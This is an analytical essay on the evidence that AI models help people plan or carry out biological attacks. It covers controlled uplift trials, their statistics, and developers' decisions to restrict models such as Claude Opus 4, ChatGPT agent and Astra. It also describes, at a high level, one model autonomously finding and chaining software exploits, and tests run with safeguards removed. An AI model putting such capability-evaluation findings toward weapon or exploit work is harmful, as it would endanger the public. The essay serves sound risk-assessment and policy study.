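AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. The researchers suspect this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, and much of AI's help would have been in finding the right source. This is plausible, but they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models refused some requests.

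The large effect also comes from few people, ten of whom gave most of the written answers. Some participants had experience testing AI models, so a typical novice might benefit less from the same tools.

### Written plans

The first controlled trials of whether AI helps people plan biological attacks came out in early 2024. RAND, an American research institute, had 15 teams plan an attack, some using only the internet and others using an AI model as well. OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students research tasks about creating a biological threat, and let half of the participants use GPT-4.

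*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) summarises such trials by dividing the average score with AI by the average score without it. The ratio was 0.94 for RAND and 1.15 for OpenAI. Neither difference from 1 was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. But the trials could also easily have missed a moderate effect, because RAND had only four to six teams in each condition and OpenAI had 25 people in each.

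Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports a different result. Participants in its trial had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. The average score with Claude Opus 4 was 2.5 times the internet-only group's, a significant difference, while the average with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.7 times as high, which was not significant.

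These ratios are less precise than they look. Anthropic tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at least twice on such planning tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues' table lists a statistically significant ratio of 2.1 for one trial and a non-significant ratio of 1.5 for the other. The model was the same, so the difference must have come from the participants, the graders, the conditions or chance. Anthropic had not published the number of participants in either trial, but Zhang and colleagues describe earlier uplift studies as extremely small, giving 8 to 10 people as an example.

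Anthropic published numerical results for Mythos Preview. It gave biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA, a task that scientists have already described in the open literature. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also wrote significantly better procedures than the six people who had only the internet.

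Nobody wrote a procedure that would have worked. The best one had two critical errors and would have failed as surely as one with ten. A lower average number of errors still matters, since someone with more time or a knowledgeable friend might correct two but not ten. But the average doesn't measure how likely a plan is to succeed, which the expected-harm formula requires.

Anthropic also ran planning exercises without a control group. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to design catastrophic scenarios, and graders judged that no plan both showed high uplift and was likely to succeed. In June, five teams of three did a similar exercise with Mythos 5. The non-expert teams reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan had critical gaps.

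Anthropic's June card describes an exercise in which six teams had 16 hours to develop a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using AI. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had removed the specialists' advantage. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

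Six teams are too few to establish that. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five, and they could also do so if specialists were slightly better. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did marginally better, though the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. The two exercises suggest that the model narrows the gap, but every team had AI, so the graders had to estimate how much time it saved.

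### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of hands-on work, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants spent eight weeks on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The only virus they made was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy.

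Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received safety training and four hours of lessons in using AI, but were not taught laboratory techniques or told which materials to choose. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

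The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so.

AI appeared to help with some parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance among all participants but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. Since the researchers tested four tasks separately, one significant result could be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which is stronger evidence, although the steps are not independent because someone who fails at an early one can't reach the next.

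Participants' accounts help explain why the benefit was modest. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. For DNA assembly, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and beginners had trouble getting accurate answers from them. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

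### What nine successes can show

The main result of the Active Site trial depends on nine people. The ratio of the two success rates is

(4 ÷ 77) / (5 ÷ 76) = 0.052 / 0.066 = 0.79

Taken literally, AI reduced a novice's chance of success by about a fifth. To see how uncertain this is, one can calculate the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm, which is roughly

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65

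The uncertainty is large because so few people succeeded, and almost all of it comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the logarithm of 0.79 and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a different method and got 0.24 to 2.62.

The data are therefore about as consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters as with AI multiplying them by 2.6. If two more people with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18, and journalists might have reported that AI helped.

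*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will find a significant effect if there really is one of a given size. Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. But the work turned out to be much harder, and only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, so it would probably have missed an increase in the success rate to 12.4%. Five people succeeded without AI, so 13 would have had to succeed with it for the difference to be significant. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have 90% power to detect a doubling of the success rate.

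The trial was much better at detecting very large effects. If AI had made novices five times as likely to succeed, about a third of the AI group would have finished, and the trial would have detected the effect about 99% of the time. The interval also rules out a fivefold effect, at least for these people, tasks and models. The finding of "no significant difference" is still compatible with a smaller effect.

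Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, though they chose the method after seeing how few people had finished.

Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. According to METR, the result led several of them to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the experts and superforecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift. A trial of this size could detect an effect that large, but it would probably miss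 a smaller one that still mattered.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main trials. A result above 1 means that people with AI did better than people with only the internet.

| Trial | Models | Participants | Refusals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, attack plans | From 2023 | 15 teams | On | 0.94, not significant |
| OpenAI, research tasks | GPT-4 | 50 experts and 50 students | Off for the experts | 1.15, not significant |
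| Anthropic, acquisition plans | Claude Opus 4 | Number not published | Off | 2.5, significant |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, computer-based tasks | From mid-2025 | 57 novices | On | About 3.4, significant |
| Active Site, laboratory work | From mid-2025 | 153 novices | Classifiers off | 0.79, not significant |
| Anthropic, virus procedure | Claude Mythos Preview | 12 biologists with the model, 6 without | Off | Significantly better procedures, none complete |

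The most useful comparison is between the two trials of mid-2025 models. The trial by Zhang and colleagues (Scale AI and SecureBio) found a large effect, while Active Site's laboratory trial found none. Both used novices and many of the same models, so the age of the models can't explain the different results. The difference in tasks probably explains most of it. Novices in the first trial could copy a correct answer from a screen, whereas those in the laboratory had to carry out correct instructions by hand, over several days, without contaminating anything. The laboratory trial also had a stricter measure of success, because a participant who completed two of the three core tasks still counted as a failure.

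The contrast between RAND's trial and Anthropic's 2025 trial is harder to interpret. The designs were similar, but Anthropic used newer models and switched off their refusals, while RAND's participants lost time when models refused to answer. The newer models may be more helpful, refusals may have hidden how much RAND's models could help, or both. Testing the same models with refusals on and off would separate the two explanations.

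Expertise could increase or reduce the benefit people get from a model, because beginners have more to learn but experts ask better questions and notice more of its mistakes. In OpenAI's 2024 study, GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, though the experts also had a version that refused less. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had made a standard procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient in laboratory tests. Active Site's beginners struggled with a related task. OpenAI's figure measures the procedure's efficiency rather than people's performance, so it isn't comparable with the 0.79, but it suggests that skilled laboratory staff could get far more from a model than beginners do.

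The results may also depend on how much time participants have. Active Site's participants had 156 hours of laboratory time, much more than the two days in Anthropic's planning trial, but a determined attacker might spend years. The AI group had got further by the end of Active Site's trial, so it might have finished ahead with more time. The internet group might also have caught up, as people who start slowly often do.

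### Does harmless work predict dangerous work?

All of these trials use a *proxy task*, a safer activity that stands in for the dangerous one. Active Site's proxy was unusually realistic, but participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to find materials or set anything up. They also worked on the steps as separate tasks, and the DNA task was simpler than the real one.

These simplifications make the whole process look easier than it is for both groups, but their effect on uplift is less obvious. A trial that provides a stocked laboratory will underestimate uplift if AI is most useful for planning and finding materials, but it may overestimate uplift if the steps it leaves out depend mainly on hands-on skill. METR thinks it is still unknown whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world uplift.

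In a 2024 pilot study, Anthropic had eight people carry out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but nearly everyone did surprisingly well, and a task can't show much uplift if most people succeed without AI. The core sequence in the Active Site trial had the opposite problem, since almost nobody completed it. A good proxy needs to be hard enough that many people fail and easy enough that some succeed, and it is difficult to know before a trial whether a task meets both conditions.

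Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more systematic way to choose proxies. Researchers would score each task on features such as complexity, required expertise and time, and use the scores to calculate how similar the proxy is to the dangerous task. They would then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. This would improve on choosing proxies by intuition, but researchers can't collect data on the most dangerous tasks, so they would still have to extrapolate to those. One suggested standard is also low, because it counts a proxy as valid at a correlation of 0.25, which would account for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the dangerous task.

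### Measuring people and models together

Vaccaro and colleagues argue more broadly that safety research should measure what people can do with a model as well as what the model does by itself. A model can give a dangerous answer that nobody manages to use, or a series of harmless-looking answers that a skilled person combines into something dangerous. A written test misses both cases. Red-teaming often stops once a model has produced something harmful, before anyone finds out whether a user could act on it.

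They recommend comparing at least three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Their main measure is

U = H+AI / H

where H+AI is the performance of people with the model and H is their performance with ordinary tools. A second ratio divides H+AI by whichever is better, the people alone or the model alone. It shows whether the person adds anything to the model.

The study by Zhang and colleagues included all three conditions on some tests. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 0.104 alone and 0.413 with AI, while the models averaged 0.411 by themselves. U is therefore about 4, but the second ratio is almost exactly 1, so the novices did no better than they would have by passing on the model's answers. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 0.253, about half of the 0.492 that the models scored alone.

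If novices get little uplift from a model because they ignore its good advice, their results could improve as people become more used to AI, even if the model stays the same. Better training for novices won't help if the model itself knows little. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to look at. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, did not do significantly better at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped much.

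The ratio U is five both for a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and for a rise from 10% to 50%, though the second would produce a hundred times as many additional successes. U is also infinite when nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. That makes sense if the task is impossible without AI, but in a small trial the control group may have failed by chance. With Active Site's success rate of 6.6%, a control group of six would have no successes about two thirds of the time.

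Their advice on statistics is more persuasive. Most research tries above all to avoid false alarms, but here overlooking a dangerous model may be worse. They therefore want trials with 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold uplift. They also want researchers who report no effect to show that the data rule out an effect of that size. The Active Site trial meets this standard for a fivefold effect but not for a twofold one, so whether it was big enough depends on how much uplift would be dangerous.

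One objection is that trials like these measure the average effect on participants, and someone trying to make a weapon is unlikely to be average. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped some participants, such as those with better reasoning scores or more experience in biology, more than others at growing cells. But all the participants were beginners earning an hourly wage, and the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. METR wants researchers to start on trials with teams of experts, which would be much harder to run because experts are scarce and success at new research is difficult to define.

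### How far have the models moved on?

Human trials are slow enough that better models can be released before the results are published. The RAND and OpenAI trials tested models from 2023. Participants in the Active Site trial started with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks. By the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, better models were available. Anthropic has since released the Mythos models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

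Anthropic's trials, in which people write a procedure for reconstructing a virus, come closest to a continuous record. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, participants scored 1.32 times as high as the internet group with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 times with Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Opus 4.5. The average number of critical failures rose from 5.6 with Opus 4.5 to 6.6 with Opus 4.6, then fell to 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Participants using Opus 4.5 had four days to complete their 16 hours, while the others had three, so part of the change may not be due to the models. Newer models have generally helped more, but the changes from one model to the next are too uncertain to project forward.

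These results all come from written tasks. A similar improvement in the laboratory would be unsurprising, since the 2025 models' mistakes about sequences and materials held beginners back, and newer models may make fewer of them. Beginners would still have to handle the cells themselves.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a formula fitted to past trials to predict each new model's uplift from its scores on written tests, and running new human trials when the prediction is worrying. There are still too few comparable trials to fit such a formula well. METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year alongside the faster tests. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, but much of that work went into designing tasks that others could reuse. Most of the cost is also fixed, so researchers can add another model fairly cheaply once they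 have recruited the participants.

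## Is the evidence strong enough to justify restriction?

The Active Site trial took more than a year, but developers have to decide whether to restrict a new model before releasing it. They therefore use the evidence available by then, usually written tests, expert opinions and perhaps a small planning trial. In biology, this evidence has often left developers unable to rule out a dangerous ability, and they have restricted users despite the uncertainty. Whether those restrictions were justified depends on how strong the evidence was and how strong it needed to be.

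### Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic sorted its protections into AI Safety Levels. Until then, its models had the baseline protections of level 2 (ASL-2). Level 3 (ASL-3) added classifiers that block help with weapons in real time, and much stronger security for the weights. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy weapons, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below that capability threshold.

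Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without having determined whether the model required it. The company said that acting early would let it test and refine the protections before they became necessary, and that it might remove or adjust them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

Anthropic's trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon shows why it was unsure about Opus 4. People using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, below the threshold of 2.8 times that Anthropic had set for the trial. However, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report puts the Opus 4 score at 63%, give or take 13 points, and the internet-only score at 25%. The threshold therefore corresponds to a score of 70%, which is within the margin for Opus 4. People using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, give or take 11 points, which is clearly below 70%, and Anthropic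 left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

So Anthropic had some positive evidence of danger, as well as a lack of proof that the model was safe. But every participant who used Opus 4 still made critical errors, and the 2.8 threshold is based on marks for written plans. Nobody knows how much more likely an attack becomes when the average plan's mark rises from 25% to 70%. Anthropic itself finds it hard to tell from the results how much the model would help a real attacker, because it doesn't know how skilled attackers are and experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters.

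### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The test results were mixed. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the model did no better than earlier ones, though all beat the human average of 40%. It was better than earlier models at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but not as good as the median expert. SecureBio gave it ten questions that depended on finding obscure publications, and it answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with the model found its knowledge close to a specialist's, but also found errors that could set a moderately experienced person back by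 months. An outside review of the system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, judged that the model performed similarly to o3.

OpenAI had not treated o3 as High, so it needed a reason to treat ChatGPT agent, a similar model, differently. It argued that its models were already very close to the threshold, and that several small improvements can together push a model over it. This is a good argument for looking at the total change, because a developer that considered only the size of the latest improvement might never act. But it doesn't show where the threshold lies, since the same reasoning would have supported a High rating for o3 or for the model after ChatGPT agent.

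Boaz Barak of OpenAI defended the decision, saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards, although OpenAI could not be sure they were needed (Fortune, 2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence. OpenAI used almost identical wording when it rated GPT-5 High.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already questioned this kind of reasoning. It concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concerns, and called for studies of the whole chain from acquiring a biological agent to releasing it. The evidence about capabilities became stronger in 2025, but none of the tests of ChatGPT agent covered the whole chain. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, worry instead that developers reassure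 themselves by overrating the need for hands-on skill. Their example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work, but it is weaker evidence about work with viruses and no evidence of how much a chatbot would have helped him.

### Astra

OpenAI's decision about Astra began in the same way. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, but by September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

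OpenAI reports that, in between, Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it discovered new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

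This is much stronger evidence than any developer has in biology, because the testers could watch the model do the dangerous task itself. They can attack a copy of a browser on an isolated computer, see whether the attack works, and report the flaw to the browser's maintainers, but no one can safely do the equivalent with a pathogen.

Even so, OpenAI's conclusion goes a little further than the evidence it announced. One way to meet the Critical threshold is to attack "many" well-protected critical systems without human help, but the announcement describes attacks on only one browser and one operating system. It is reasonable to infer that a model able to break into both could break into others. The finding also had less effect because OpenAI had paused some work on Astra and tightened its security weeks earlier, when it only suspected that the model was at Critical.

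### Restrictions below the threshold

Anthropic imposed the broad biology block on Fable 5 in June 2026 even though it had concluded that the underlying model, Mythos 5, had not reached CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons. In September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 either.

The negative finding had some support. In Anthropic's trials, biologists write a procedure for recovering a virus. Anthropic had decided that an average of at least 1.8 critical errors would let it rule out the higher level of danger, and participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. The automated tests were less reassuring. Even the older Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on questions about creative biological engineering, compared with 0.14 for people with doctorates. Anthropic treated this as a weak signal, because it is unclear what score would correspond to the threshold.

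The finding for Mythos 5.1 relied heavily on only three experts' ratings of its help with chemical weapons. If one of the two who compared it to a specialist had agreed with the third, the median rating would have fallen from 3 to 0. Anthropic may have underestimated the model's ability to design RNA sequences because it limited the model to a million tokens of text, worth about $50. The human experts had two or three hours, which would cost several hundred dollars at a specialist's wage.

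Anthropic's conclusion is still probably right on the public evidence, because the model repeatedly showed poor strategic judgement and CB-2 requires the ability to replace a world-leading specialist. But the method will be harder to use as models improve, since there are few suitable experts and their assessments take time.

The threshold also requires stronger evidence to find that a model has reached CB-2 than to find that it hasn't. Anthropic needs evidence that the model could take an expert team most of the way to a weapon before it finds that the threshold has been reached, but one step at which the model seems unreliable is enough to find that it hasn't. Nobody can ethically test the whole process, so there will nearly always be such a step, and even a developer acting in complete good faith would tend to conclude that its model was below the threshold.

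Intermediate warning levels could help. A developer might promise certain safeguards if a model halves the time a team needs for a harmless design task, or if experts rarely have to correct it. The developer could measure both, and would have to set the levels before seeing the results. Users would also know in advance what would trigger a restriction. But earlier triggers restrict people on weaker evidence. Anthropic already did this in June, so the practical choice may be whether to do it by a published rule or case by case.

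### Changing the definition

Anthropic also changed the definition of CB-2. In February 2026 the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors make and use such weapons, but by August it covered models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the February wording, that statement would have come close to a finding that the models met the threshold.

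The revision raised the ability a model must have, which favours Anthropic, but it also lowered the harm the model must threaten. The February threshold required potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the current one requires only comparable damage. A model could meet the 2025 threshold for known weapons by helping people obtain, produce *or* deploy a weapon, but it must now help them both get one and deploy it.

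Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the new CB-2 a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will look only at that scenario. He no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a developer to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a model that seems dangerous but falls just short as though it had crossed. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions this way. But he wants them to keep their commitments even when a threshold looks foolish, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make an exception.

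One reply is that the early thresholds were guesses, and that "significantly help" is so vague that two honest evaluators could disagree about almost any capable model. Replacing it with more specific wording makes sense. But when a developer changes a definition while its models are close to the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. Anthropic could avoid much of this suspicion by publishing its verdict on the first affected model under both the old and the new wording.

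Vagueness is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at only 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and the scores measure written commitments rather than conduct. But a company can't explain how much evidence of risk would justify a restriction until it has decided how much risk it will accept.

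### Checks by outsiders

An outside review can find mistakes even when the conclusion is correct. When METR reviewed the February Risk Report's case that automated research posed very little risk, it criticised the staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had neglected the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

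METR's criticism shows that a company can publish a poorly supported determination after months of careful work, but it concerned a different threshold, so it doesn't show that the biological determinations are wrong. Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess for other risks, but disclosed no outside assessment of the model's biological and chemical abilities. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the Risk Reports, but The Next Web reported that it had not requested one for the August report.

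### How much harm would a restriction avert?

Even a perfect determination would not settle whether to restrict users, because what a model can do is only one of the things that matter. A simple rule puts them together. The expected number of deaths that a safeguard averts in a year is

p × q × H × e

where p is the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, q is the added chance of an attack in a year if it does, H is the number of deaths in an attack, and e is the share of that added risk that the safeguard removes. The restriction is worth having if this benefit exceeds its cost to everyone it affects.

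The table works through some invented values.

| Case | p | q | H | e | Expected deaths averted per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.2 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Attack 100 times less likely | 0.2 | 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ability certain | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Ability certain, attack 100 times less likely | 1 | 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 5 |

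Testing a model mainly helps to estimate p, the probability that it has the dangerous ability. A conclusive positive result would raise p from 0.2 to 1, which increases the estimate of deaths averted fivefold at most. Disagreement about q, the likelihood of an attack, can easily change that estimate a hundredfold. Someone who thinks attacks are very unlikely would expect the safeguard to avert only 5 deaths a year even if the model certainly had the ability. Someone more worried about attackers would expect it to avert 100 even if p were still 0.2.

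A conclusive *negative* result is more powerful because it reduces p to zero, which removes the case for the restriction whatever the other values are. But developers can rarely get one in biology now that models pass the written tests.

The rule uses a single p, although ability comes in degrees, and it ignores differences in the size of attacks. A safeguard might also deter people from trying at all, and e would have to include that effect. But the rule helps to show what people disagree about. Two experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about the restriction because they have different views of terrorists.

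### How likely is an attack?

Researchers can't learn q by testing a model, because q depends on how many people want to cause a pandemic, how many of them would try if a model could help, and whether they would succeed at all the other steps. Biological attacks have been rare and have killed few people, so history offers little guidance. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concedes that nobody has solid real-world statistics from which to quantify the risk. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its staff disagree about how large the risk is.

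*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, estimates how much AI could increase the risk that individuals or very small groups start an epidemic. Its model multiplies the number of people able to make a suitable virus by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that nobody stops them, and the chance that the attack starts an epidemic. It then estimates the deaths. In the main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps with the rest of the plan. Righetti estimates that, without further safeguards, this would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0% and add about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

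That makes q about 0.0085, more than eight times the invented starting value. With p at 0.2 and e at 0.5, a safeguard would avert about 1,200 deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own, somewhat lower estimates. Their median estimate was an increase from 2,000 to 8,000 expected deaths a year, so the same safeguard would avert about 600.

These estimates support restriction, but they are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths with AI's help runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, and the reviewers' from 550 to 250,000. The reviewers made their estimates after reading Righetti's, which may have drawn them towards similar numbers. The most doubtful input is probably the share of capable people who would try. Righetti's baseline is between 0.01 and 0.3 per million a year, depending on their training, and any error in it changes the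 estimated deaths proportionally.

The assumption about ability is easier to test by experiment. By a standard calculation, the Active Site results are consistent with novices' success rate changing by anywhere from about −10 to about +7 percentage points. They therefore count against a ten-point increase from the models of mid-2025, at least for similar people and tasks. Newer models might help novices more. If they don't, p is low under Righetti's definition, and the estimate of 12,000 deaths describes a situation that doesn't yet exist.

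Mowshowitz summarises the probabilities Anthropic has published for each step from attempting to build a novel weapon to using it. Anthropic gives each well-resourced threat actor a 1 to 10% chance of attempting such a weapon, each attempt a 1 to 10% chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5 to 20% chance of being used per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such actors would produce. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, and Mowshowitz thinks even the top may be too low, partly because of the risk of accidental release. These figures are for the total risk, only part of which would be due to AI.

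### How much proof is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how strong the evidence for a hypothesis must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner compared testing a drug for a poisonous ingredient with checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. People should demand much more evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone. Philosophers call the danger of such errors *inductive risk*.

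The decision rule makes Rudner's point exact. A developer should restrict a model when

p > C ÷ (q × H × e)

where C is the yearly cost of the restriction, expressed as the number of deaths that would be equally bad. Suppose C is 5. With the starting values, the denominator is 500, so a 1% chance that the model has the ability is enough. If an attack is a hundred times less likely, the denominator is 5, and the restriction only breaks even when the ability is certain. The phrase "cannot rule out" is therefore a sufficient reason for some restrictions and not for others. A developer that uses it should say roughly how probable it thinks the ability is, because failing to rule out a 30% chance is very different from failing to rule out one in a million.

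Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. Here, the people who test a model would estimate p, and someone with responsibility for the public would weigh the consequences. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that settling on a probability already involves deciding that the evidence is good enough. That seems right, but Jeffrey's division of labour would still be an improvement. At present the developer usually does both jobs and publishes a verdict, so a reader who accepts its tests but disagrees with it about attackers can't easily work out what to conclude.

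Developers often describe their decisions as precautionary. Under the precautionary principle in its simplest form, people should guard against a serious possible harm without waiting for proof, and whoever creates the risk bears the burden of proof. Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of this principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. It would forbid both releasing a model that might help a terrorist and withholding one that might help find a vaccine. Sunstein accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided people also consider the costs and dangers of the precautions.

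Daniel Steel defended precaution in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) by adding two conditions. A precaution must be *consistent*, so the standard of evidence used to justify it must not also count against it. It must also be *efficient*, meaning the least burdensome of the consistent precautions. Suppose a developer treats any plausible route to a pandemic as enough to justify a restriction. It must then ask whether blocking biologists could plausibly allow a pandemic to spread, for example by slowing work on a vaccine. If it could, a broad block fails the consistency condition unless vaccine researchers can get access another way. Steel's version avoids the paralysis that worried Sunstein, although people can still disagree about what counts as plausible.

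The burden of proof also depends on whom the restriction protects. Dworkin wanted a heavy burden on anyone who restricts people for their own good. Mill allowed society to consider interfering when there was a "definite risk" of damage to others, and failing to rule out danger does not establish one. But Opus 4 came close to a threshold that Anthropic had set in advance, and Astra performed strongly in OpenAI's tests before the company announced anything. This evidence gave each developer a reason to act before being certain. Restricting ChatGPT agent is harder to justify, because it was very similar to a model that OpenAI had released without a High rating.

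The virology student should not have to prove anything in any of these cases, because she can't show what the model is unable to do and has no access to the versions without safeguards. The developer chose to build and sell the model, holds most of the evidence, and can pay for more. It should therefore have to make the case that the release is safe and that the restrictions are justified.

### Could a large enough catastrophe justify anything?

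The rule seems to let a developer justify any restriction by imagining a bad enough catastrophe. Suppose a developer imagines a pathogen that could kill all eight billion people, and puts the added chance of this at one in ten million a year. With p at 0.2 and e at 0.5, the safeguard still averts 80 expected deaths a year, almost as many as with the starting values. Yet nobody could check whether the true chance was one in ten million or one in ten billion.

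H and q are not independent. A pathogen that kills everyone would be far harder to make than one that kills a million people, so a developer that raises H has to lower q, possibly by much more. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic considers it implausible that a pathogen alone would cause human extinction. Restriction could also cause huge harm, since it might delay work that would prevent the next natural pandemic, and estimates of that harm are just as hard to check.

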